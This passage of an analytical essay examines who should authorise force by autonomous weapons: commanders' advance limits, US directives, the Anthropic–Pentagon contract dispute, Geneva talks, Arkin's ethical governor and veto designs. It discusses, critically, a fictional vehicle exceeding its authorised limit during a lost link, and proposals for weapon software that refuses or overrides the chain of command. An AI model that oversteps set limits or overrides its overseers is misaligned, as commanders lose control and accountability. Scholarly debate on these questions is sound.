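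Another of her examples, the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, is hard to reconcile with the proposal. A detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster there, and she concludes that commanders must be free to depart from their plans. An advance control directive has to be more detailed than an order to soldiers, because soldiers can fill in what the order leaves out. Goose Green therefore counts against such directives, unless their limits are narrow enough that little can go wrong within them.

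### Giving the machine a mission

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want machines to fit into mission command, a philosophy of Prussian origin that most Western armies claim to follow. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the general method and the result wanted, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. "Disciplined initiative" is the doctrinal term for independent action that stays within the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. It also tends to need a constant radio link, which an enemy will try to break.

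Their proposal, mission command, has the commander convey an aim and leaves the machine to work out actions that serve it, whereas Devitt's advance control directive has the commander approve a bounded set of actions. The machine may also split its task and delegate the pieces to other machines. In the launcher case, one munition might send two others to search a wood that the commander had never thought about. Designers and officers would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences modelled on the legal, ethical and doctrinal factors that guide a commander. They would not try to predict every action, which the paper describes as impossible in some circumstances.

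The paper itself leaves it uncertain how much of mission command can carry over to a machine. It cites an earlier assessment of six common principles, which found that risk acceptance suits machines but mutual trust does not, because trust has to run in both directions. For shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, the answer was "Yes and No", depending on the context. These four are the principles a machine would need to interpret an order sensibly.

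The paper's worked example is a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

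Most people would want this for a casualty. On a one-hour journey, the vehicle exceeds its limit by 72 seconds, and the casualty might have died if the vehicle had waited beside the tree. The same reasoning would be alarming in a munition. Suppose the commander wants launchers destroyed but has banned strikes within 500 metres of the monastery. The link is down, and a launcher about to fire stands 480 metres from the monastery. A munition that "relaxed" the limit to serve the commander's intent would break the condition on which the commander had judged the attack lawful, and later approval could not undo the strike.

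American policy already rules this out for weapons. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints. The rule would not apply to the evacuation vehicle, which is unarmed, but the contrast shows how far the mission-command model can extend to the use of force. A machine may be free to choose its route or divide up a search, but it must keep to the limits that protect civilians even when breaking one would serve the mission.

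### What American policy requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's directive of January 2023, calls for both commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without choosing between them. But much of its detail suits a commander who decides in advance. Engagements must occur when and where commanders and operators intended. The definition of an unintended engagement includes civilian damage beyond what the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement allow.

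Before formal development begins, three senior officials must verify that the design allows for human judgement, stays within its limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the developers must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls and its users' training allow people to exercise judgement. Tests must cover realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the weapon, and must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must complete a full review, and someone must monitor the surroundings and the data for changes that could cause failures.

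Approval also covers only what the officials examined. If the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the weapon needs another review before development and again before fielding. Munitions approved for hunting launchers in an empty desert would probably need a new review before being used in a farming valley. This requirement is the directive's strongest safeguard against a commander relying on a weapon in a place where nobody has tested it.

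These reviews cannot replace the commander's judgment, however. Officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, but they do not assess particular situations such as the 300 lorries or the monastery. The Pentagon's standard is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level. The directive notes that this does not mean never engaging a target. The officer who orders the launch decides what is acceptable in each case. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unguided munitions.

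In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, which still appeared to be missing in early December, well past its deadline. The update must ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the phrase about human judgement will remain.

The doctrine for choosing targets has moved faster. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that it did not release, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely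 autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The statement describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But "human monitoring" means a person on the loop, while the official promised a person in the loop. An operator who monitors may be able to stop a strike, but someone must have decided earlier to allow it. If the Pentagon follows the approach in the new chapter, commanders will have to decide more in advance, and the limits they set will matter more.

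The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the organisers want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump a nominee for its commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the organisers write that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if the legislation does not come. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and does not mention who approves a strike.

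### Whether a supplier may limit the chain of command

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, was about whether anyone besides commanders may set the limits. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

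After the government refused the terms, Trump moved to bar federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label intended to keep foreign saboteurs out of national security systems. Anthropic sued. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

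The Pentagon's position follows from the case for the commander. If an officer is responsible for an attack, a company should not be able to switch off the software halfway through it. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

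A remote switch controlled by a company would clearly breach that policy, but it is less clear whether a clause that both sides accept before delivery would. The Pentagon can refuse the clause and buy elsewhere without any commander losing anything mid-operation. But if the company later decided that the military had broken the clause and withdrew its service, a unit that relied on the software would be no better off than if the company had used a remote switch. The memorandum also orders agencies to make it faster to adopt models from several vendors, which would leave commanders less vulnerable to any one company's decision.

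An argument for the supplier also starts from the commander's role. Whoever built the software may know better than any officer how it fails, and a commander who lacks that knowledge cannot judge an attack in advance. Devitt compares this to medicine, where a patient's consent is not valid if they were told only part of the truth. She holds that a commander whose advisers withhold relevant facts is not truly deciding either. This supports requiring the manufacturer to disclose known weaknesses, and perhaps allowing it to refuse sales for purposes the product cannot safely serve. It gives less support to letting the manufacturer control how the armed forces use what they have bought. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would carry more authority if it came from a legislature or a treaty rather than a sales contract, but in 2026 no legislature or treaty had imposed one.

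### The elements adopted in Geneva

In September 2026 the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The elements cover the chain of command, limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and deactivation. In the launcher case, the limits would be rocket launchers only, 40 minutes, the 5 km square and six strikes. Deactivation would mean someone could call off the munitions.

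A commander settles most of these elements before an attack, which is why supporters of advance decisions can accept them. Türkiye reads them as not requiring constant direct human control. On that reading, a commander could satisfy them by setting tight limits and keeping a way to stop the weapon. Those who want a person closer to the strike can answer that being able to deactivate the weapon is of little use unless someone is watching and knows when to do it. The Red Cross wants users to supervise the weapon wherever that is feasible. For every delegation to accept a text, it had to allow both views.

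The talks' general phrase for the human role, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", has the same flexibility. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group adopted it after moving away from "meaningful human control", and they present their proposal as consistent with that change. But the phrase still contains the word "control", and the control that suits a ship under missile attack may not suit a road full of lorries.

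In 2019, Australia had offered the Geneva group a fuller version of the view that the commander should decide in advance. As Devitt summarises it, control runs through five stages: the legal and policy basis for the design; testing, legal review and training; strategic guidance before deployment; the government's decision to deploy; and the decision to employ the weapon, with its targeting permissions and rules of engagement. At every stage people narrow what the weapon may do. This account usefully includes the engineers and ministers who are left out when control is pictured as one person at a screen, but four of the five stages are over before anyone knows which attack the weapon will take part in.

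None of this binds a commander yet, because the November review conference only gave the experts two more years. Until governments agree on more, the existing law of armed conflict and national orders determine what limits an officer must set.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

The main objection to deciding in advance is that a commander cannot know what the machine will encounter. Supporters reply that the commander can limit the attack until there are few enough possibilities to judge. A calculation for the launcher case shows how much this helps.

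Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. Across the whole 25 sq km, with all 300 lorries parked, it will mark about nine launchers and three lorries. A quarter of the marked vehicles are then civilian, and six munitions that strike marked vehicles at random will hit one or two lorries. Now suppose scouts have seen four of the launchers in one square kilometre, and the commander limits the search to that square. If the lorries are spread evenly, 12 of them are inside, and the software will mark an average of 3.6 launchers and 0.12 lorries.

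The commander has to cut the time as well as the area, because lorries move. At 30 km an hour, a lorry crosses the small square in two minutes. Over 40 minutes, steady traffic would bring about 240 lorries past the munitions, and most of the benefit of the smaller area would disappear.

| Limits on the hunt | Lorries examined | Lorries marked as launchers | Launchers marked | Lorries' share of marked vehicles |
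|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sq km, lorries parked | 300 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 1 sq km, lorries parked | 12 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 1 sq km, steady traffic, 40 minutes | 240 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 1 sq km, steady traffic, 4 minutes | 24 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 6% |

The limits that the commander sets beforehand thus make the same software much safer or much more dangerous. This is the best evidence for the supporters' reply, and it explains why the Geneva elements cover both area and duration.

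The calculation depends on the 1% figure, which comes from tests. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That confidence reflects how well the image fits the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. An enemy can fool it with cardboard wheels, or fog can make every vehicle look like a truck. Such errors affect many vehicles at once. If fog makes the software mistake every lorry for a launcher, all 12 lorries in the small square may be at risk together, and a calculation based on clear weather is useless.

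A cap on the number of engagements helps however badly the software fails, because two munitions can make at most two wrong strikes. A cap therefore matters more to a commander than its place near the end of most lists suggests. For any strike to be lawful, the commander still needs good grounds to believe that the targets will be launchers, but a cap limits the harm if those grounds turn out to be false.

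Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", the Associated Press reported. A commander with good test results could have that confidence before a launch over an empty salt flat, but would have to limit the hunt severely to have it among moving lorries. A hunt confined to one square kilometre for four minutes leaves out six of the ten launchers and depends on scouts who have already found the other four. If those scouts can still see the launchers, the commander could simply ask them to confirm each target.

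## The view that the machine should decide, or be able to refuse

Operators and commanders can get frightened, angry and tired in combat. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that a well-designed machine could one day follow the law of armed conflict better than they do. Other researchers have a more modest proposal, in which people would still order every strike but software in the weapon could block one.

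A machine allowed to authorise force can kill people whom nobody chose to attack. If it is only allowed to refuse force, it cannot add to the strikes that people order, but its mistakes let a target escape or, in defence, let an attacker through. Someone can therefore consistently support the veto and still oppose letting a machine authorise force.

### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

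Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect machines to be perfect. He compares them with soldiers, and thinks they could eventually do better for six reasons:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain.
- It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- Designers can leave out the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes.
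- Soldiers under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks robots need not share this weakness, which may have contributed to the 1988 disaster in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.
- Software can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can.
- A robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might deter some.

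Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat people. On exhaustion, Arkin cites a Second World War study which found that 98% of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat.

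These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that a machine would do better. Much of the misconduct also happened face to face, where no loitering munition would replace the soldier. The argument from fear supports remote control as much as autonomy, since the operator in the launcher case sits far from the launchers and has no reason to shoot first in self-defence. Arkin replies that people who kill from far away can become numb to it.

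A machine without emotions would also lack the reluctance to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, in which only 15% said they had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians dispute the figure. Arkin takes such findings as a sign that soldiers lack an "offensive spirit", but the same reluctance may sometimes save a civilian.

### Arkin's design, step by step

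Arkin won a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office after proposing the project in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, which doubted that the Pentagon would ever use the result. The central component is the "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that plans the robot's behaviour and the weapons, and works as follows:

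1. Before the mission, people write the rules as constraints that software can process. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, come mainly from the law and stay in the robot's long-term memory. Obligations, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement and last for one mission.
2. During the mission, the planning software proposes an attack.
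3. The sensors classify the target and attach a certainty to the result. Other software lists relevant facts, for instance that the target is inside the approved area or close to a hospital.
4. The governor checks the prohibitions. If the attack would violate even one, the governor blocks it.
5. The governor checks the obligations. At least one must require the attack, because Arkin does not think it enough that the law allows it.
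6. A collateral-damage estimator tries different weapons and release positions. It looks for the combination that will destroy the target with the least other harm, and compares that harm with a limit.
7. If the attack passes every check, the weapon may fire. Otherwise the governor withholds permission and reports why.

The whole test fits on one line:

**Fire only if (c ≥ t) and no prohibition applies and at least one obligation applies and (D ≤ L(n)).**

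Here c is the certainty about the target, t is the threshold that people set before the mission, and D is the expected collateral damage. L(n) is the most damage that the rules accept for a target of military importance n. In the prototype, the researchers used invented limits:

| Importance of the target (n) | Most collateral damage accepted (L) |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
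| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

In the launcher case, a prohibition on striking near cultural property would stop an attack on the launcher in the monastery courtyard. The governor would probably not save the farm workers. If the sensors classified their grain lorry as a launcher with enough certainty, no prohibition would apply and the governor would be obliged to attack it. The governor applies its rules to the information it receives and cannot independently check whether that information is correct.

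A second component, the responsibility adviser, is used by the people who send the robot out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. A user enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The adviser shows each obligation to use force in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and the user must accept the obligations one at a time. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

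An operator can stop an attack at once from the console, but to permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must send separate codes, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen shows them which rules they would be breaking, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding the governor to permit an attack, and suggest that designers might leave this option out so that the system could err only by not firing. That is too hopeful, because the governor itself can wrongly permit an attack, for example on a grain lorry.

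The override can also allow the weapon to fire when the operator meant to prevent it. Arkin and colleagues use an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire, and a bus then pulls up beside the target, so the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon can fire. The two-code rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again each time the governor's setting changed, so a plain "stop" command would be safer.

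### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The planning software proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as cultural property. The researchers based this scenario on a real event in 2006, when American forces, without such software, declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

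In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The estimator finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would leave both buildings undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack because the estimated damage is within the limit. In both simulations, the researchers assumed that the aircraft had identified the enemy correctly, and they made up the weapon data.

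To test the adviser, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. The test does not show that a hurried officer would read them or act differently afterwards. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments on whether the advice improves compliance with the law.

These demonstrations show that the program runs as designed. No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to test whether a fielded weapon can apply the law of armed conflict, or to compare such a weapon with soldiers facing the same targets, though armed forces may have run such trials in secret. For now, Arkin's claim that machines could outperform soldiers is a prediction.

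### A weapon that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) think Arkin expects too much of software. They doubt that a program can reason reliably about everything the law permits, including proportionality, and propose giving it a much shorter list of things to avoid. They suggest this might prevent, for example, a guided bomb from striking a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses, or a missile from hitting a Red Cross facility.

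In this scheme, people choose the target and send its details to the weapon, which never proposes a target itself. While the weapon is on its way, its software looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, for protected sites, and for signs of surrender, which could include electronic beacons. If it detects something protected that the strike's planners did not expect, it abandons the attack, follows a fail-safe instruction and records what happened.

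The word "expect" limits the veto a good deal, because the munition can refuse only when it finds something the planners did not foresee. If they knew about the monastery and ordered the strike on its courtyard anyway, the munition would carry on, even if that was a bad decision. Galliott and Scholz chose this rule partly so that an enemy could not gain immunity just by painting a red cross on a building that planners had already examined.

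It also does not protect civilians who carry no symbol. A grain lorry has no red cross on its roof, and farm workers who do not know that a munition is overhead will not signal surrender. Galliott and Scholz's weapon could therefore have killed the same three people. Developers could add more signs to the list, such as children or a crowd, but each would require a harder judgement and bring the design closer to Arkin's.

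Surrender is difficult even for a machine that can only refuse to attack, because the weapon must detect the signal in time and the surrendering soldier must have a way to send it. Nardacci (2026), who founded an advocacy group on the subject, argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* that some safeguards of this kind may be part of complying with existing law and not just a policy choice. If surrender came to depend on beacons, an army could withhold them from its own troops. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list this danger among the possible consequences, along with complacency and the transfer of responsibility.

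Operator complacency could cancel the benefit of software that can refuse. Suppose operators wrongly approve strikes on 50 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles they examine, and the software blocks 40 of those strikes. Ten vehicles are hit instead of 50. But if operators come to rely on the software and wrongly approve 250 strikes, the same software blocks 200 and lets 50 through, as many as without it. (These figures leave out the lawful strikes the software would also block, whose number depends on the mix of vehicles.) In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. A label such as "ethical weapon" might encourage them to do so.

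*Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) presents opposing views on whether anyone should build these systems. Galliott warns that a blanket ban on AI in weapons would have unintended consequences. Such a ban would also rule out the veto he proposes. Forge thinks a moral person should not do weapons research at all. Most campaigners' current demands would not settle this dispute, because they concern weapons that select targets, and Galliott and Scholz's weapon does not.

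### Robot rules of engagement

Galliott and Scholz's veto responds to what the weapon detects near the target. In 2021 two lawyers, Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, proposed software that would examine the order itself. Their "robot rules of engagement" have four stages:

1. Authentication: did the order come from someone entitled to give it?
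2. The basic law: is the target a military objective, is the expected civilian harm proportionate, and have the attackers taken the practicable precautions? The software keeps repeating these checks while the attack proceeds.
3. Wider rules: does the order comply with other treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement? This stage is also meant to pick up orders given out of revenge or self-preservation.
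4. The outcome: let the order go ahead, keep checking, or refuse.

Refusal comes in three strengths. In a passive refusal, the software alerts the person who gave the order to the problem and allows them to give a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it also adds safeguards against similar orders. A battalion commander who ordered a strike on the monastery might get a warning, a rejected order, or a system that no longer accepts orders to strike there.

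Grimal and Pollard argue that software could disobey more easily than soldiers, since it faces no court martial and no comrades who might call it a coward. But people would have to choose which reasons justify refusing an order, and states disagree. An American lieutenant who refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war illegal failed to persuade the courts and left the army with a damaging discharge. A German major who refused to work on a project that might have supported the same war won his case in 2005, because the court upheld his freedom of conscience. Grimal and Pollard choose a standard between the two that covers more than manifestly unlawful orders but leaves out human dignity, which they consider too vague to program.

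Grimal and Pollard's test needs everything that Arkin's governor needs, and also a way to detect motives. An order to destroy a launcher is worded the same whether the officer wants to protect a town or avenge a friend. Grimal and Pollard illustrate the rules with invented scenarios ranging from a landmine, which cannot refuse anything, to a nuclear launch. They did not build or test the software.

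### Who may override a refusal

In their nuclear scenario, Grimal and Pollard recommend only a passive refusal, in which the software urges caution but leaves the decision to humans. But they conclude that the software should abort a nuclear launch if any of its checks raises a warning, and that it should be able to override the chain of command. Galliott and Scholz do not settle who could overrule their weapon. Arkin's two codes remain the most definite proposal.

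A sensible rule would distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about law. Suppose a munition turns away from a launcher because its software has detected a red cross. If the operator can see that the "cross" is a farm supplier's logo, the software has made a factual error, and the operator should be able to correct it with a second person's agreement. The second person is needed because the operator may be making the mistake that the veto exists to catch. But if everyone agrees that the vehicle is a working ambulance and the commander wants to strike it anyway, a second person's agreement cannot make the attack lawful.

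Arkin and colleagues also leave room for an override in cases of "imminent catastrophe". They borrow from the philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that leaders facing such a catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. The treaties contain no such general exception, so an override built for that purpose would be a tool for deliberately breaking the law. It is safer to leave it out, as the researchers themselves suggest.

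The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on the task. If a munition wrongly refuses to attack a launcher, the launcher may fire on a town before another munition can reach it. If a ship's gun wrongly refuses to fire at an incoming missile, the crew may not get another chance to stop it, and two officers could hardly exchange codes in the seconds available. A veto therefore suits planned attacks on ground targets better than last-ditch defence. It also has to work when the radio link is down and nobody can correct it, so the commander must choose beforehand between accepting some wrongful refusals and some wrongful strikes.

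Grimal and Pollard compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's error by lowering the nose. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. Their simplest answer for a robot that wrongly disobeys is to reprogram it, which would help with later orders but would come too late for the attack it had wrongly stopped.

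A weapon that can refuse to strike need not undermine the chain of command, which the White House's June memorandum requires military AI to respect. If the commander has approved the conditions for refusal, a munition that turns away from a hospital is carrying out that earlier order instead of the later order to strike. Refusal conflicts with the chain of command when a manufacturer sets the conditions, or when officers have not been told what they are.

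### Whether software can make the judgements

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, rejected lethal autonomous targeting in a 2010 article. (Amanda Sharkey wrote the later article on dignity.) Wood (2026) cites him in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* among the critics who argue that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that separate civilians from fighters, or active fighters from those surrendering or incapacitated. One such case is the ICRC's example of a civilian stealing weapons from an army base, because no camera can record the civilian's motive.

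Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, so the failures of older software do not prove Sharkey right today. Better recognition only partly answers him, because detecting a rifle does not reveal what the person carrying it intends. Arkin conceded much of this at the time, listing the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. His main safeguard was for the machine to hold fire when its certainty fell below a threshold. That helps only if the machine estimates its certainty accurately, and fog or a decoy can make the estimate unreliable.

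Wood answers the critics differently, arguing that the rule of distinction regulates how people use weapons and does not require each weapon to draw every distinction itself. The law protects people whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight, so a weapon that might meet them must either detect their condition or be limited to attacking people who are clearly still able to fight. Wood also points out that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults, which makes identification harder for people as well as machines.

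This is a good reply to anyone who says that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but it does little to support Arkin's larger hope. If a weapon is lawful because the commander sent it where there were no farmers to mistake for fighters, then the commander made the important judgement.

Proportionality is another difficulty. Arkin's estimator does two jobs that are easy to confuse. Finding the release position that causes the least harm is a calculation, and a computer can compare far more positions than a staff officer could. Deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive is a value judgement. In Arkin's design, people make that judgement when they fill in the table of limits, which the machine then applies to cases they have not seen.

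The prototype's table allows "high" damage for the most important targets, and since there is no higher category, it sets no limit on damage for these targets. Engineers could add one, but they would still have to decide how many farm workers' deaths to accept for destroying one launcher. The answer changes from hour to hour, because a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded camp matters more than an identical one that has run out of rockets. Someone, or some other program, must therefore keep updating the target's importance during the attack.

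Enemies will also try to deceive the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss road-sign experiments by two groups of researchers, neither of which was testing a weapon. The first group put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, which made an image classifier classify every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign. The second group showed such signs to a system that first had to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised all of them as stop signs. Galliott and Scholz conclude that the first result depended on neatly cropped pictures. They want developers to publish the software and training images so that others can test them in realistic conditions. Publishing them would also help an enemy look for weaknesses.

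Deceiving a machine does less harm if the machine can only refuse attacks than if it can also authorise them. If an enemy paints a false red cross on a launcher and the munition turns away, a lawful target survives and the enemy may have committed perfidy, the crime of abusing protected status. If the enemy hides a real red cross, the munition may hit a hospital, but a munition without the refusal software would have hit it too. If software can authorise attacks, an enemy who disguises a school bus as a launcher could cause a massacre that no person ordered.

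### Is a better average enough?

Even if machines made fewer mistakes per attack than soldiers, total harm could still rise if armies attacked more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in two of every 100 attacks and a machine does so in one. If the machine is so cheap that an army launches 500 attacks instead of 100, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises from two to five.

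An average also hides where the mistakes happen. Software might do very well against tanks in open country and badly in farming valleys, and a commander in a valley needs the figure for valleys. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that reliability should be judged for a particular task and user, not in general. The law also applies to each attack separately, so a weapon's excellent record would not excuse an officer who sent it against people who were visibly surrendering.

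None of this gives soldiers a right to keep making worse mistakes. If a machine reliably killed fewer civilians in the same attacks, a commander who refused to use it would have to justify that refusal to the victims, and could do so only with an argument such as the one from dignity. Bellaby argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their code restricts them. Arkin's case can hold even if Bellaby is right, since it depends on what the weapons do and not on whether they understand it.

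However, he compares the machine only with soldiers who are afraid, furious or exhausted. An operator at a safe distance, with time to look and a weapon that can refuse, would avoid many of the same failings. A machine that decides alone would have to do better than that operator and weapon together to justify removing the operator.

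## How each division of authority affects the protection of civilians and property

The law of armed conflict sets out an attacker's duties but, with few exceptions, lets armies choose who carries them out. How well a division of authority protects civilians therefore depends on whether each duty is assigned to someone with the facts, time and power to carry it out.

### Whom the rules bind

The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians and contains the rule of proportionality, Article 52 protects civilian objects, and Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take. More than 170 states have joined, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom. The United States and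 Israel have not, so they are bound by customary law instead. In a talk published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian-law institute in Sanremo, a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces gave a personal view of the difference between the treaty and customary law. Customary law requires everyone to take some precautions, but states disagree about how closely it matches Article 57.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and refrain from an attack likely to do excessive harm. A separate clause requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it turns out to be unlawful, but does not specify who must do this. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads that clause as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something during the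 operation that the planners did not know.

The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol sets no lower limit on the rank of those who "plan or decide" upon an attack. A large majority of the delegations that negotiated the text wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The commentary concludes that an army's high command must instruct even low-ranking personnel well enough to make such decisions correctly.

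Switzerland worried that Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions would give junior officers responsibilities that belong to senior ones. When it ratified the Protocol in 1982, it made a reservation that the paragraph bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. The reservation also covered the duty to cancel an attack, so a Swiss drone operator who saw farm workers on a lorry would have had no duty under that paragraph to stop the strike. No other state set a threshold by rank. Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005).

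The United Kingdom's declaration, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, limits the duty to cancel an attack to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop it. This sensibly excuses a gunner whose shell is already in the air, but it also lets an army shrink the duty by giving fewer people the power to abort. A sensor technician who notices the farm workers but lacks that power would have no duty to cancel on the British reading, while on Quéguiner's the technician would presumably have to alert someone who could stop the attack.

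If the operator decides each attack, even a corporal becomes one of "those who decide" under Article 57 and has all the duties that come with that role, as does the commander who planned the operation. If the commander decides in advance, the commander keeps those duties, and an operator who is watching must cancel the attack when the article requires it. The treaty cannot bind software, because software is not a person. Article 57 can be read as requiring an analysis but not a human to perform it, in which case a machine may do the analysis if it does so well enough. Even then, whoever orders the launch has decided upon an attack and must answer for relying on the machine.

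### Who may order an attack on cultural property

The treaties on cultural property are the exception, because they specify ranks. The 1954 Hague Convention protects buildings and objects of great importance to cultural heritage, presumably including the monastery in the launcher case. A Second Protocol added further rules in 1999. Both treaties give extra protection to a limited number of listed sites, called "special" protection in the Convention and "enhanced" protection in the protocol.

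| Protection of the site | Rule | Who may decide to attack it |
|---|---|---|
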